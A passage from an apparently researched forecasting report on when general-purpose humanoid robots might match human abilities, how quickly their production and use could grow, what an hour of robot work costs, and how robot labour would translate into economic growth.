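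Waymo's plans have been optimistic. Sherwood News reported that Waymo's chief executive expected a million paid rides a week in 2026, but in mid-November the company still put the number at over half a million. Stumpf reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company also wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. It had 4,488 in November, so it would have had to add about 3,500 in six weeks.

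The dates this precedent suggests for robots depend on how far along robots are now. If Figure's 2026 test in unfamiliar homes resembles the 2007 contest, the equivalent of the Phoenix service would come in 2039 and a fleet of a few thousand in 2045. If it resembles the 2012 test drive, those dates become 2034 and 2040.

General-purpose robots could develop faster than driverless cars did. They benefit from neural networks and chips that driverless cars had to wait for, and a robot folding towels can stop when it is unsure. But driving is a single job, and a general-purpose robot has to do many. Brooks points out that a car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, while a humanoid has around 80 joints. Most physical work also involves touching things, which a car has to avoid. The advantages probably matter more for a useful household robot, and the difficulties matter more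 for a robot that can do nearly any physical job.

### The record of robot forecasts

In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but more than sixty years later they can't. Slow adoption doesn't explain the error, because he was forecasting the machines' capabilities rather than their use by firms.

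In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second and that a supercomputer would manage this by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed several years early. In a 1999 article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to do simple chores by 2010, including dusting and taking out the garbage, and to match human intellect by 2040. In Epoch's 2026 assessment, taking out the garbage was still a laboratory problem. Computers improved at least as fast as Moravec expected, but robots gained practical skills more slowly, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasting robots from computing trends.

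Company executives have done no better at forecasting. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 of their forecasts about driverless cars from around 2017. By Brooks's count, 18 were due to come true by the end of 2025 and none had, although the result depends partly on how strictly he defines "driverless".

These failures justify some doubt, but not certainty that the next forecast will fail too. People can predict an invention too early for decades before it arrives, and those who mocked driverless taxis in 2018 can now ride in one. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a starting estimate from the length of the wait alone. If people have waited *n* years for something, the chance that it arrives in the next *m* years is roughly:

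*m* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Counting 61 years from Simon's forecast, the rule gives a chance of 10 ÷ 71, or about 14%, that the gap will close in the next ten years. The rule doesn't account for anything researchers have learned in those 61 years, so it is only a check on more detailed estimates.

Brooks has published a review of his own forecasts every year since 2018, which makes him unusually easy to judge. Many of these forecasts name a year before which something will not happen. Such a forecast fails only if the event happens before that year, so a decade of slow progress would give him a good record, and his misses are more informative than his successes.

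The most important one concerns driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like such a service, eight years early. He doesn't treat this as a clear miss, because the cars rely on remote staff. But the definition of a human-matching robot allows some remote help, and a forecaster who applies the same standard to cars should count his prediction as a clear miss.

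He was too optimistic elsewhere. He thought electric cars might reach 30% of US sales as early as 2027, but they made up less than 8.5% in 2025. He also thought a laboratory might show a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house as early as 2025, but by mid-2026 he had seen no plausible demonstration. He describes his forecasts overall as slightly too optimistic.

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" over the ten years to 2036. If he is right, no robot will match human capabilities in the near term. However, later events have cast doubt on some of his other recent judgements. In mid-2026 he dismissed the homes in humanoid videos as movie sets, but that September Figure tested its robot in 30 real homes. He also said that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would matter to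 the success of driverless cars in the United States. But by 11 November 2026, Tesla had registered 1,302 robotaxis in Texas, five more than Waymo, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). This weakens his claim but does not disprove it, because registered cars are not necessarily in service.

In his essay on time scales, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment. If solid demonstrations of general-purpose robots date from about 2026, mass use would come after 2046.

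He supports these figures with examples such as the Unix operating system and electrification, not with a systematic sample. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening the cycles, he replied that people always make the mistake of thinking this time is different. That describes past hype well but doesn't show that the cycles can't shorten. His own scorecard includes an exception, since he did not foresee that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow by 38% a year for eight years. Robots could also visibly affect growth well before they reshaped the economy.

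### What if AI does the research?

Past waits may be a poor guide if AI takes over much of the research. The argument for a sharp acceleration in robotics has four premises:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work of AI research, including choosing experiments, writing code and interpreting results.
2. This makes the research as a whole much faster, not just some of its steps.
3. Better AI research also produces better robots, because software is the main thing holding them back.
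4. Physical work, such as trials, data collection and building hardware, does not slow the process down much.

The evidence for the first premise became much stronger in 2026. In September, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks lasting a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

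Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Even a large share of the work may give only a modest increase in speed. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go about 35% faster. The same arithmetic applies to robotics, where some of the work is physical:

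overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (physical share + desk share ÷ desk speed-up)

| Share of robotics research that is desk work | Desk work 3 times faster | Desk work 10 times faster | Desk work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Nobody appears to have measured the share of robotics work done on computers for the field as a whole, and it probably varies. A team improving a planning model may do most of its work on computers, while a team developing a robotic hand has to build one, test it until it breaks and order new parts.

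AI can already help with the software. In a later evaluation on RoboDojo, AI agents wrote tools for Astra to use, and it scored 46.9%, about twice its earlier result. But most of these tools were for particular tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* also describes a skill that raised the score on one task from 0 to 80 but did not help on two of the four other tasks tested.

The strongest objection to the argument is that physical tests, such as the 5,000-hour run for a robot hand, take time no matter how clever the researcher is. Collecting data is also slow, and a general AI model can't yet replace the people who operate robots to collect it. In a pick-and-place test, Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts when it controlled the robot directly. At that rate, collecting one good example would take four attempts on average.

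Supporters of fast progress can reply that simulation and large fleets of robots shorten the wait. Better AI could also make simulators more realistic. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which success in simulation closely tracked success on real robots, once researchers had corrected for differences in the controls and camera images. Simulators are still weakest at modeling friction and soft materials.

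Robots can gather real-world experience in parallel. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 7.3 million hours a year. Extrapolating from GE-Act 2.0's results gave rough estimates of 4 million to 75 million hours needed for a 90% success rate on unfamiliar tasks. The fleet would take between six months and ten years to collect that much, and 10,000 robots would take between three weeks and a year. But someone has to build the robots and reset their tasks.

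Some tests can't run in parallel. Ten robot hands can complete a combined 5,000 hours of testing in three weeks, but each will have run for only 500 hours, so the test won't show what wears out after 4,000.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that Forethought describes as rough, argues that advanced robots would create a further feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. This loop could matter a great deal once capable robots exist, but it can't do much to make the first ones arrive sooner, because it needs robots that can already run a factory.

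Robotics research could plausibly become about 1.5 times faster within a few years, since that would only require half of it to be desk work and that half to go three times faster. Tripling the speed of research is much harder. If half the work is physical, even instant desk work would only double the overall speed, so simulation and robot fleets would have to shorten the physical half as well.

### A worked range of dates

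These arguments can be combined in a simple model:

arrival = end of 2026 + 2 years + (years of research left at today's pace ÷ speed-up from AI)

The two years are for durability tests, safety approval and the first production line, which the model assumes AI can't shorten. There are three possible amounts of remaining research:

- **Six years.** With the two fixed years this makes eight, which is within the range from the borrowed software trends. It requires present methods to be nearly sufficient, including for jobs that depend on touch.
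- **Fifteen years.** The total of 17 is between the 13 years from the 2007 driving contest to the Phoenix service and the 19 years to the present fleet.
- **Thirty-six years.** The total of 38 is close to the 39 years since Dickmanns's freeway drive. It would fit a world where robots need new kinds of hands and sensors, and then years of data collected with them.

The probabilities in the table are judgements. The six-year case gets only 10% because the best home robot still fails almost half the time at three chosen tasks, and no robot has shown the range of skills that plumbing or nursing requires. Each cell shows the year of arrival and its probability if the two uncertainties are independent.

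| Research left at today's pace | No speed-up (50%) | 1.5 times faster (35%) | 3 times faster (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years (10%) | 2034 (5%) | 2032 (3.5%) | 2030 (1.5%) |
| 15 years (40%) | 2043 (20%) | 2038 (14%) | 2033 (6%) |
| 36 years (50%) | 2064 (25%) | 2052 (17.5%) | 2040 (7.5%) |

Adding up the cells gives these chances that a human-matching robot will be on sale:

- by the end of 2031: 1.5%
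- by the end of 2036: 16%
- by the end of 2046: about 58%

The ten-year figure is close to the 14% from Laplace's rule. The median is 2043, near the AI Impacts survey's 2042 for machines that do every task. But the survey question uses a different definition, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

A forecaster can see which assumption matters most by changing one at a time. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the slowest to the fastest case for remaining research raises the chance that the gap closes by 2036 from 16% to 36%. Moving 20 points from no speed-up to a tripling raises it only to 24%. Making the fixed period a year longer or shorter doesn't change it.

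The two uncertainties are probably not independent. If hands and touch are the main obstacle, AI-driven research would help less, and the dates in the bottom row would be later. The ten-year figure wouldn't change, because those dates are all 2040 or later already. If software is the main obstacle, AI might help much more. If a tripling were certain in the six-year case, the chance by 2031 would rise from 1.5% to 10%, while the chance by 2036 would stay at 16%.

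The estimate therefore depends mainly on how much work would remain without help from AI. A useful test would repeat Figure's trial every year with tasks the robot had never practised, some of them out of its cameras' sight, and record every minute of human help. If robots still failed at the hidden tasks while improving at the visible ones, the 36-year case would deserve more weight.

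## From the first capable robot to a large robot workforce

Human-matching robots would have very little effect on the economy until factories had built a great many of them. The number at work five or ten years after the first went on sale would depend on how fast production grew, what an hour of a robot's work cost and how quickly employers found uses for it. Here, a capable robot is one that can do enough ordinary physical jobs for employers to want it, even if it is slower than a person or needs more help than the definition of a human-matching robot allows. The closest evidence comes from the humanoids already on sale, although few of them do much useful work.

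### How many humanoids companies ship

Estimates of humanoid sales in 2025 range from 7,000 to 18,600. The lowest is from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reported by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). Its rival Counterpoint Research counted about 16,000 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and another rival, IDC, counted over 18,000 in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). The highest estimate is from the bank UBS, in a note reposted by From the Trenches World Report (2026).

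The gap exists partly because the organisations count different robots. IFR includes only robots sold for industrial and professional service work, which leaves out consumer and military models, but it does count humanoids on wheels. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, says that a robot on wheels is not a humanoid, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Unitree has a commercial reason to make this distinction, because its main competitor, Agibot, sells both wheeled and walking models. Forecasters have no reason to exclude wheeled robots that can do the job.

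The counts for 2026 also differ, but all of them show rapid growth. Counterpoint put shipments in the first half of the year at over 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other figures, 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, which took its nine-month total past 38,000, more than twice its count for all of 2025.

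Conventional robots still far outnumber humanoids. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025), and more than 600,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The 2025 figure is about 38 times Counterpoint's count of humanoids. Businesses also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

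News reports sometimes confuse humanoids with ordinary industrial robots. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), citing Reuters, explains that most of the 400,000 robots Toyota plans to add would be ordinary industrial machines, some of them replacements for old equipment. Toyota has not approved a budget for them. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), however, states that Toyota plans to deploy 400,000 humanoids.

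### Who buys them

Most humanoids go to shows, laboratories and reception areas. Counterpoint Research (2026) breaks down shipments in the first half of 2026 by use, and El Diario Web gives the more exact shares:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Guiding and serving visitors | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% |

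The last two rows come to roughly 4,000 robots worldwide. TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same six months. The apparent conflict may come from how the two sources categorize uses. If "commercial" includes shows and visitor guides, Counterpoint's shares for everything except data and research also add up to about 70%.

In 2025 the pattern was similar. IDC found that more than 85% of humanoids were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

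Places open to the public have driven the latest growth. IT Home reports that Agibot should have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, and that Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily work in pharmacies. A Counterpoint analyst says factory and warehouse projects are still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth there in early 2027. Counterpoint had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would account for 72% of installations in 2027, which would be four times their share in early 2026.

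The number of robots shipped is a poor measure of labour saved. A robot that dances at a trade fair replaces few workers, and one that collects training data may need a full-time operator.

### Forecasts for 2030

| Forecaster | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley (bank), China only | 50,000 | 446,000 |
| Forecast reported by TechNode | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| IDC (research firm) | – | over 510,000 |
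| Bank of America (bank) | 90,000 | 1.2 million |

Omdia is close to Bank of America, with more than a million a year possible by the early 2030s.

Forecasters have had to revise even their one-year figures heavily. Morgan Stanley predicted in January 2026 that China would ship 14,000 humanoids that year, then raised the number to 28,000 and later to 50,000, according to NDTV (2026). UBS forecast worldwide demand of 30,000, or 40,000 in its most optimistic case, and makers had shipped almost 40,000 by the end of September. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 looks too high, because makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last three months of the year, more than in the previous nine. IFR's forecasts for conventional industrial robots, a mature market, are much more accurate. Its forecast of 575,000 installations in 2025 was about 5% too low.

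The forecasters also have commercial interests. Banks earn fees from trading shares and arranging stock market listings, and Unitree listed in Shanghai this year. Research firms sell reports and advice to the companies whose robots they count. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from buyers, such as repeat orders from factories that have finished a trial. Commercial interests don't make a forecast wrong, however, and Morgan Stanley's first number was too low.

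Morgan Stanley also estimates that China's market will be worth $2 billion in 2026 and $15 billion in 2030. Dividing these figures by its shipment estimates gives an average price of about $40,000 per robot in 2026 and $34,000 in 2030, a small fall for a ninefold rise in volume. Prices of individual models could be falling faster than the average if sales are shifting towards larger, more expensive robots, since some small humanoids already cost less than $20,000.

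### Tesla's targets

Tesla has set the most ambitious production targets and has missed the only one that can be checked. In March 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told staff that he hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus humanoids that year. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) lists Tesla among the makers that shipped between 150 and 500. Gizmochina (2026) reported that Counterpoint gave Tesla about 5% of the world total, which would be around 800 robots. The two figures may differ partly because Tesla kept some robots for its own use. Even 800 is less than a fifth of the target.

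UBS reports that Tesla now plans a production line for a million Optimus robots, starting at the end of 2026, but Musk has said that the public won't be able to buy one until the end of 2027. He expects Optimus to be among the hardest products Tesla has tried to mass-produce, because almost all its parts are new and have no existing supply chain, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian report.

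A factory's capacity can also be well above its output. UBTECH, a Chinese maker, planned capacity for 10,000 humanoids in 2026. Counterpoint's market-share figures imply that UBTECH shipped about 4,100 in the first nine months, including a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks.

### How much work two million robots would do

If shipments grew at a steady rate to 500,000 in 2030, makers would ship about 1.1 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030. On Bank of America's numbers they would ship about 2.4 million. Suppose that two million robots are at work and, more generously, that all of them are capable. Their labour equivalent is:

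full-time workers = robots × hours worked per year × speed compared with a person ÷ 2,000

The 2,000 is the number of hours in a full-time working year. A robot that runs 20 hours a day, every day, works 7,300 hours a year. At a third of human speed:

2,000,000 × 7,300 × 1/3 ÷ 2,000 = about 2.4 million workers

The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so two million robots would add less than 0.1% to the workforce. If they all went to the United States, which has a labour force of about 170 million, they would add about 1.2%. A forecaster working on one country therefore needs to know where the robots will go.

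The total depends heavily on the robots' speed and hours. At full human speed, the same robots would do the work of 7.3 million people rather than 2.4 million. The 2.4 million would fall to 1.9 million if charging limited the robots to 16 hours a day, and to about 700,000 if they worked a single eight-hour shift five days a week.

People who supervise robots can't do other jobs at the same time. With one supervisor for every five robots, 400,000 supervisors would have to be on duty at any moment. Covering each post for 7,300 hours a year takes 3.65 full-time staff, so supervision would need about 1.5 million people, and the net gain in labour would shrink to under a million. With one supervisor for every 20 robots, the net gain would be about 2.1 million.

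The robots also wear out. A robot that lasts 15,000 hours and runs 20 hours a day needs replacing in about two years, so factories would have to build a million a year just to keep two million working.

### What an hour of robot work costs

A $30,000 robot that lasts 15,000 hours costs $2 for each hour it runs. At a third of human speed, it needs three hours to do what a person does in one, so the cost is $6 per human-equivalent hour. A supervisor who earns $30 an hour and looks after five robots adds $6 to each robot hour, or $18 to each human-equivalent hour. The total is $24:

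cost = (price ÷ lifetime in hours + supervisor's wage ÷ robots supervised) ÷ speed compared with a person

That is what the hotel in the earlier example pays its cleaner, so the robot saves the hotel no money. Different assumptions give very different answers.

| Change from the example | Robot | Supervision | Total per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | $18 | $24 |
| Robot lasts 5,000 hours | $18 | $18 | $36 |
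| Robot lasts 30,000 hours | $3 | $18 | $21 |
| Two-thirds of human speed | $3 | $9 | $12 |
| One supervisor for 2 robots | $6 | $45 | $51 |
| One supervisor for 20 robots | $6 | $4.50 | $10.50 |
| One for 20, at two-thirds of human speed | $3 | $2.25 | $5.25 |

Halving the purchase price would save only $3, as would doubling the robot's life. Cutting supervision from one person per five robots to one per 20 would save $13.50. A humanoid that needs less help is therefore more important than a cheaper one. Employers could also hire remote supervisors where wages are lower. If they paid supervisors $10 an hour, the original robot's total cost would fall to $12.

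These sums omit several costs, of which repairs are probably the largest. If the robot needed a $1,000 repair every 1,000 hours, it would cost another $3 per human-equivalent hour. Electricity would add only about 20 cents, assuming the robot draws half a kilowatt and power costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. The owner may also pay for spare batteries, installation, software, insurance, interest and damage the robot causes. Employers pay more than wages for human workers too, including payroll taxes, training and sick leave, so the fair comparison is with the full cost of employing someone.

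Idle time can matter more than any of these. A robot that works one shift a day and becomes obsolete after three years runs for only 6,000 hours, which raises the robot's share of the hourly cost from $6 to $15. Some suppliers lease robots by subscription, so they carry this risk instead of the customer. IDC found that users' acceptance of such deals had doubled in a year.

### The case for very fast expansion

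Better robots would be extremely profitable. A robot that worked at full human speed, with one supervisor for every 20 robots, would do $24 worth of work an hour and cost $1.50 an hour to supervise. Working 20 hours a day, it would earn back its $30,000 price in about ten weeks, before repairs and the other omitted costs. Employers would want as many as they could get, and makers could charge much more than $30,000 and put the profits into new factories.

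Car factories are an obvious place to build them. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and an ordinary car costs about as much as this robot. If carmakers replaced a tenth of their output with robots of the same total value, they would make about nine million robots a year. Converting by weight gives a much higher estimate. An average car weighs about 1.5 tonnes, as much as 18 robots the size of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, so the same tenth of output would yield more than 160 million robots a year. Value is probably the better guide, because a robot has many more motors, sensors and precise gears per kilogram than a car does.

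Carmakers have converted their factories on a large scale before. In 1942, American carmakers stopped making cars for the public and started making tanks, aircraft and engines. Some carmakers already have a stake in robots. Hyundai, for example, owns Boston Dynamics, which plans to have the capacity to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year in 2028.

Robots might then help to build more robots. Counterpoint reports that both Tesla and Figure plan to use robots on their own production lines. That would save only the wages in the final factory. The effect would be much larger if robots also made the motors, processed the metals and built the next factory, because wages are a large part of the cost at each of these stages. Forethought's "industrial explosion" is the extreme case, in which robots do all the physical work of making more robots and factories. A million robots would become about a billion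 in ten years if their number doubled every year, or 32 million if it doubled every two years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why the loop might start suddenly. It estimates that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once AI does as much research as people, technology would therefore advance much faster, and a rapid expansion of industry would probably follow. According to the paper, however, fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, as the engineering of robot hands does, would speed up less.

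The loop also depends on robots being able to do nearly every job in the supply chain. Suppose robots can do 90% of the work needed to make a robot and people must do the other 10%. The same number of people could then produce ten times as many robots, but growth would stop there until someone automated the remaining bottleneck tasks.

### What would slow it down

At around 80 joints per humanoid, building nine million robots a year could require as many as 720 million motorised joints, most with their own gears and sensors. Suppliers would have to build factories for these parts and order the machine tools to equip them. Carmakers can contribute buildings, trained staff and experience of mass production, but they don't have existing production lines for parts such as robot fingers.

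Small, powerful electric motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. After China restricted exports in April 2025, Musk told investors that the restrictions had affected Tesla's Optimus robot. New mines and refineries outside China could ease the shortage, but they usually take years to open.

**Energy.** Electricity would not limit early growth. Two million robots, each drawing half a kilowatt for 7,300 hours a year, would use about 7 terawatt-hours, around 0.02% of the world's electricity. Half a billion robots would use about 6%, not counting the mines and factories that supplied them, and the industry would need many new power stations.

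**Safety rules.** Walking robots couldn't do most service jobs if they had to work behind fences. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says that industrial standards also cover durability and consistent performance. Makers of conventional robots have spent decades learning to meet such standards, but makers of a new humanoid have to show from scratch that it meets them. Regulators may move faster once they have accident records from large fleets, but those records won't exist until the fleets are operating.

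**Workplaces.** Employers differ greatly in how many robots they use, even when they can all buy the same machines. South Korean manufacturers have 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, seven times the world average of 152, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). Part of the gap comes from what each country makes, since robots are well suited to electronics and car factories. Wages and engineering skills probably matter too.

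A robot that matches human capabilities could work in an existing workplace, but its owner would still have to decide who assigns its work, who repairs it and who pays when it injures someone. IDC reports that more than 80% of users plan to have robots moving goods or loading machines within three years, but many of those plans may be for trials as small as the carmakers' pilots.

### Five and ten years after the first capable robot

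Suppose that makers build 100,000 capable robots in the first year, roughly twice the number of humanoids that Counterpoint expects them to ship in 2026. Suppose also that each robot lasts two years, runs 20 hours a day and works at a third of human speed. The table uses three rates of production growth. The lowest, 38% a year, matches the growth in Falcon 9 launches. The middle rate, 80%, is close to the rate in the forecasts of about 500,000 humanoids in 2030. The highest, 150%, is slower than humanoid shipments have grown in 2026, but it continues for a decade.

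| Growth in production per year | At work after 5 years | Share of world workforce | At work after 10 years | Share of world workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.6 million | 0.02% | 3.1 million | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1.6 million | 0.06% | 31 million | 1% |
| 150% | 5.5 million | 0.2% | 534 million | 18% |

The shares are labour equivalents, before subtracting supervisors. After five years, even the fastest growth gives a robot workforce equal to 0.2% of the human one. After ten years, the results differ by a factor of about 170. The highest requires factories to build about 380 million robots in the tenth year, four times the number of vehicles the world makes now. Anyone who uses the highest result has to explain where the parts, magnets and power would come from.

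If the first capable robot goes on sale around the end of 2031, the five-year columns apply to a forecast that ends in 2036. An earlier arrival would leave more time, but in the worked estimate of dates, a human-matching robot had only a 1.5% chance of being on sale by the end of 2031. A slower or more closely supervised robot could arrive sooner, but each machine would add less labour.

The starting number could be much too low. If makers are already building a million humanoids a year when the software becomes good enough, and the existing bodies can run it, every figure in the table would be ten times higher. At 80% growth, the robots would then equal about 0.6% of the world's workforce after five years. The trials described earlier, with skilled operators at the controls, would help show whether the existing bodies are good enough.

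## Turning robot capability into growth figures

A modest number of capable robots would affect the economy much as any cost-saving machine does, and a forecaster can estimate the gain by multiplying a few percentages. This method becomes unreliable once machines are plentiful enough to change which kinds of work are scarce. Forecasts of 18% or 30% growth a year come from models with machines that plentiful, and they depend heavily on the models' assumptions about physical work.

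### Task accounting

If icing cakes makes up 5% of a bakery's costs and a machine does it for 20% less, the bakery's total costs fall by 1%. A result in economics called Hulten's theorem applies the same sum to a whole economy:

productivity gain = share of all costs affected × average saving on those costs

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used it to estimate what AI would add to US total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. His calculation has five steps:

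1. **Find the tasks AI could affect.** He took ratings of thousands of work tasks and weighted each occupation by its total pay. AI could affect 20% of US labour tasks.
2. **Keep those worth automating.** A study of computer vision found that automation would pay for itself within ten years in 23% of the tasks it could affect. Applied to all of AI, that leaves 20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks.
3. **Estimate the saving in labour.** In one experiment AI made customer-service staff about 14% faster, and in another it made people about 40% faster at writing tasks. The average is 27%.
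4. **Convert it to a saving in total cost.** Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the total saving is 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%.
5. **Multiply.** 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

TFP would therefore be 0.66% higher after ten years, which adds about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. An earlier draft of the paper gave 0.71%, which some summaries still quote. GDP would rise by more than TFP, because a more productive economy attracts investment. Capital receives 43% of private business income, so if the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, the gain in GDP is 0.66% ÷ (1 − 0.43), or 1.16%.

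Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. For harder tasks he assumes a labour saving of only 7%, which lowers the ten-year TFP gain to 0.53%. He counts a task as easy if it has a clear outcome and a simple rule for reaching it. That test would be a poor guide to robots. Turning a key and folding a towel have clear outcomes, but both are still difficult for robots.

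The multiplication is simple, but the inputs are very uncertain. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two other estimates that use the same method. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the evidence on each input differently from Acemoglu and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, about ten times his figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Cunningham reports its result as a 1.5% gain in productivity by 2035.

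### The same sum for robots

To forecast growth from robots, a forecaster first needs to know what share of the economy's labour costs goes to physical tasks. Direct estimates are hard to find. Cunningham quotes Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, who in 2023 put cognitive work at about 60% of the economy, measured by the pay that goes to cognitive tasks. That leaves 40% for everything else, some of which may be neither clearly cognitive nor clearly physical, such as keeping a patient company. One third is therefore a reasonable assumption for physical tasks, and 40% a reasonable upper figure. Both figures are derived from a round number that Baily and his colleagues used as an illustration.

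Labour accounts for 57% of all costs, and physical tasks account for a third of that, or 19% of the total. The gain depends on how many of those tasks robots take over and how much cheaper robots are than workers.

| Physical tasks robots take over | Saving on those tasks | Ten-year gain if physical tasks are 1/3 of labour cost | Ten-year gain if they are 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
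| 25% | 45% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 5.7% | 6.8% |

The top row adds about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth, and the bottom row adds between 0.6 and 0.7. These are gains in output from the same labour and capital. If investment rises in proportion, as in Acemoglu's GDP estimate, a 0.6% gain becomes 1% and a 5.7% gain becomes 10%.

The savings in the table are plausible for good robots. With one supervisor for every 20 machines, the robot in the earlier cost example did an hour's human work for $10.50, 56% less than a $24 wage. The number of robots needed is a bigger problem. Taking over 10% of physical tasks in the United States means doing about 3.3% of the country's work, equivalent to 5.7 million people. That takes about 4.7 million robots working at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day. Taking over 50% takes about 23 million, three-quarters of all the robots that would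 exist worldwide ten years after the first capable one if production grew by 80% a year. A forecaster who assumes 50% is therefore making a strong assumption about how many robots factories can build, as well as about what the robots can do.

The calculation also assumes that workers who lose a task to robots can do something equally useful instead. In the bottom row, robots displace about a sixth of all labour. If a tenth of the displaced labour stayed idle, the economy would lose about 1% of its output, and the gain would fall from 5.7% to under 5%.

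### Why scarce physical work limits growth

Task accounting works best for small changes because it holds each task's share of costs constant. But when a task becomes much cheaper, its share of total costs falls, so further savings on it matter less. Lighting, for example, is so cheap that halving its price again would hardly affect most firms.

Suppose that the economy has only two tasks, desk work and physical work, and that each initially accounts for half of all costs. How much extra desk work is worth depends on how easily it can stand in for physical work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, when the price of physical work rises by 1% relative to desk work, firms reduce their use of it relative to desk work by only 0.5%. Output is then:

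output = 2 ÷ (1/desk work + 1/physical work)

Both quantities start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If desk work increases tenfold and physical work stays the same, output is 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. As desk work grows further, the first fraction approaches zero, so output can never more than double. The table compares this with an elasticity of 1, where the tasks can replace each other more easily.

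| Desk work | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Share of income going to physical work, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 67% | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 91% | 3.16 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 99% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% | Unlimited |

The third column shows how physical work becomes a bottleneck. When drafting a building's plans costs almost nothing, nearly all of the building's cost is construction.

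The ceiling is sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.2, output could rise by at most 19%, while at 0.8 it could rise up to 16-fold. Nobody has measured the elasticity between all desk work and all physical work, and it probably rises over time as firms find ways to save on whatever is scarce. The ceiling also depends on the share of physical work. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1 divided by that share, so it is three times today's output if the share is a third.

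People can also change jobs. If machines did all the desk work and every office worker moved to physical work and did it equally well, the amount of physical work would double and the ceiling would rise from two to four. Retraining would take years, and some people could not do physical jobs, so in practice the ceiling would lie between two and four.

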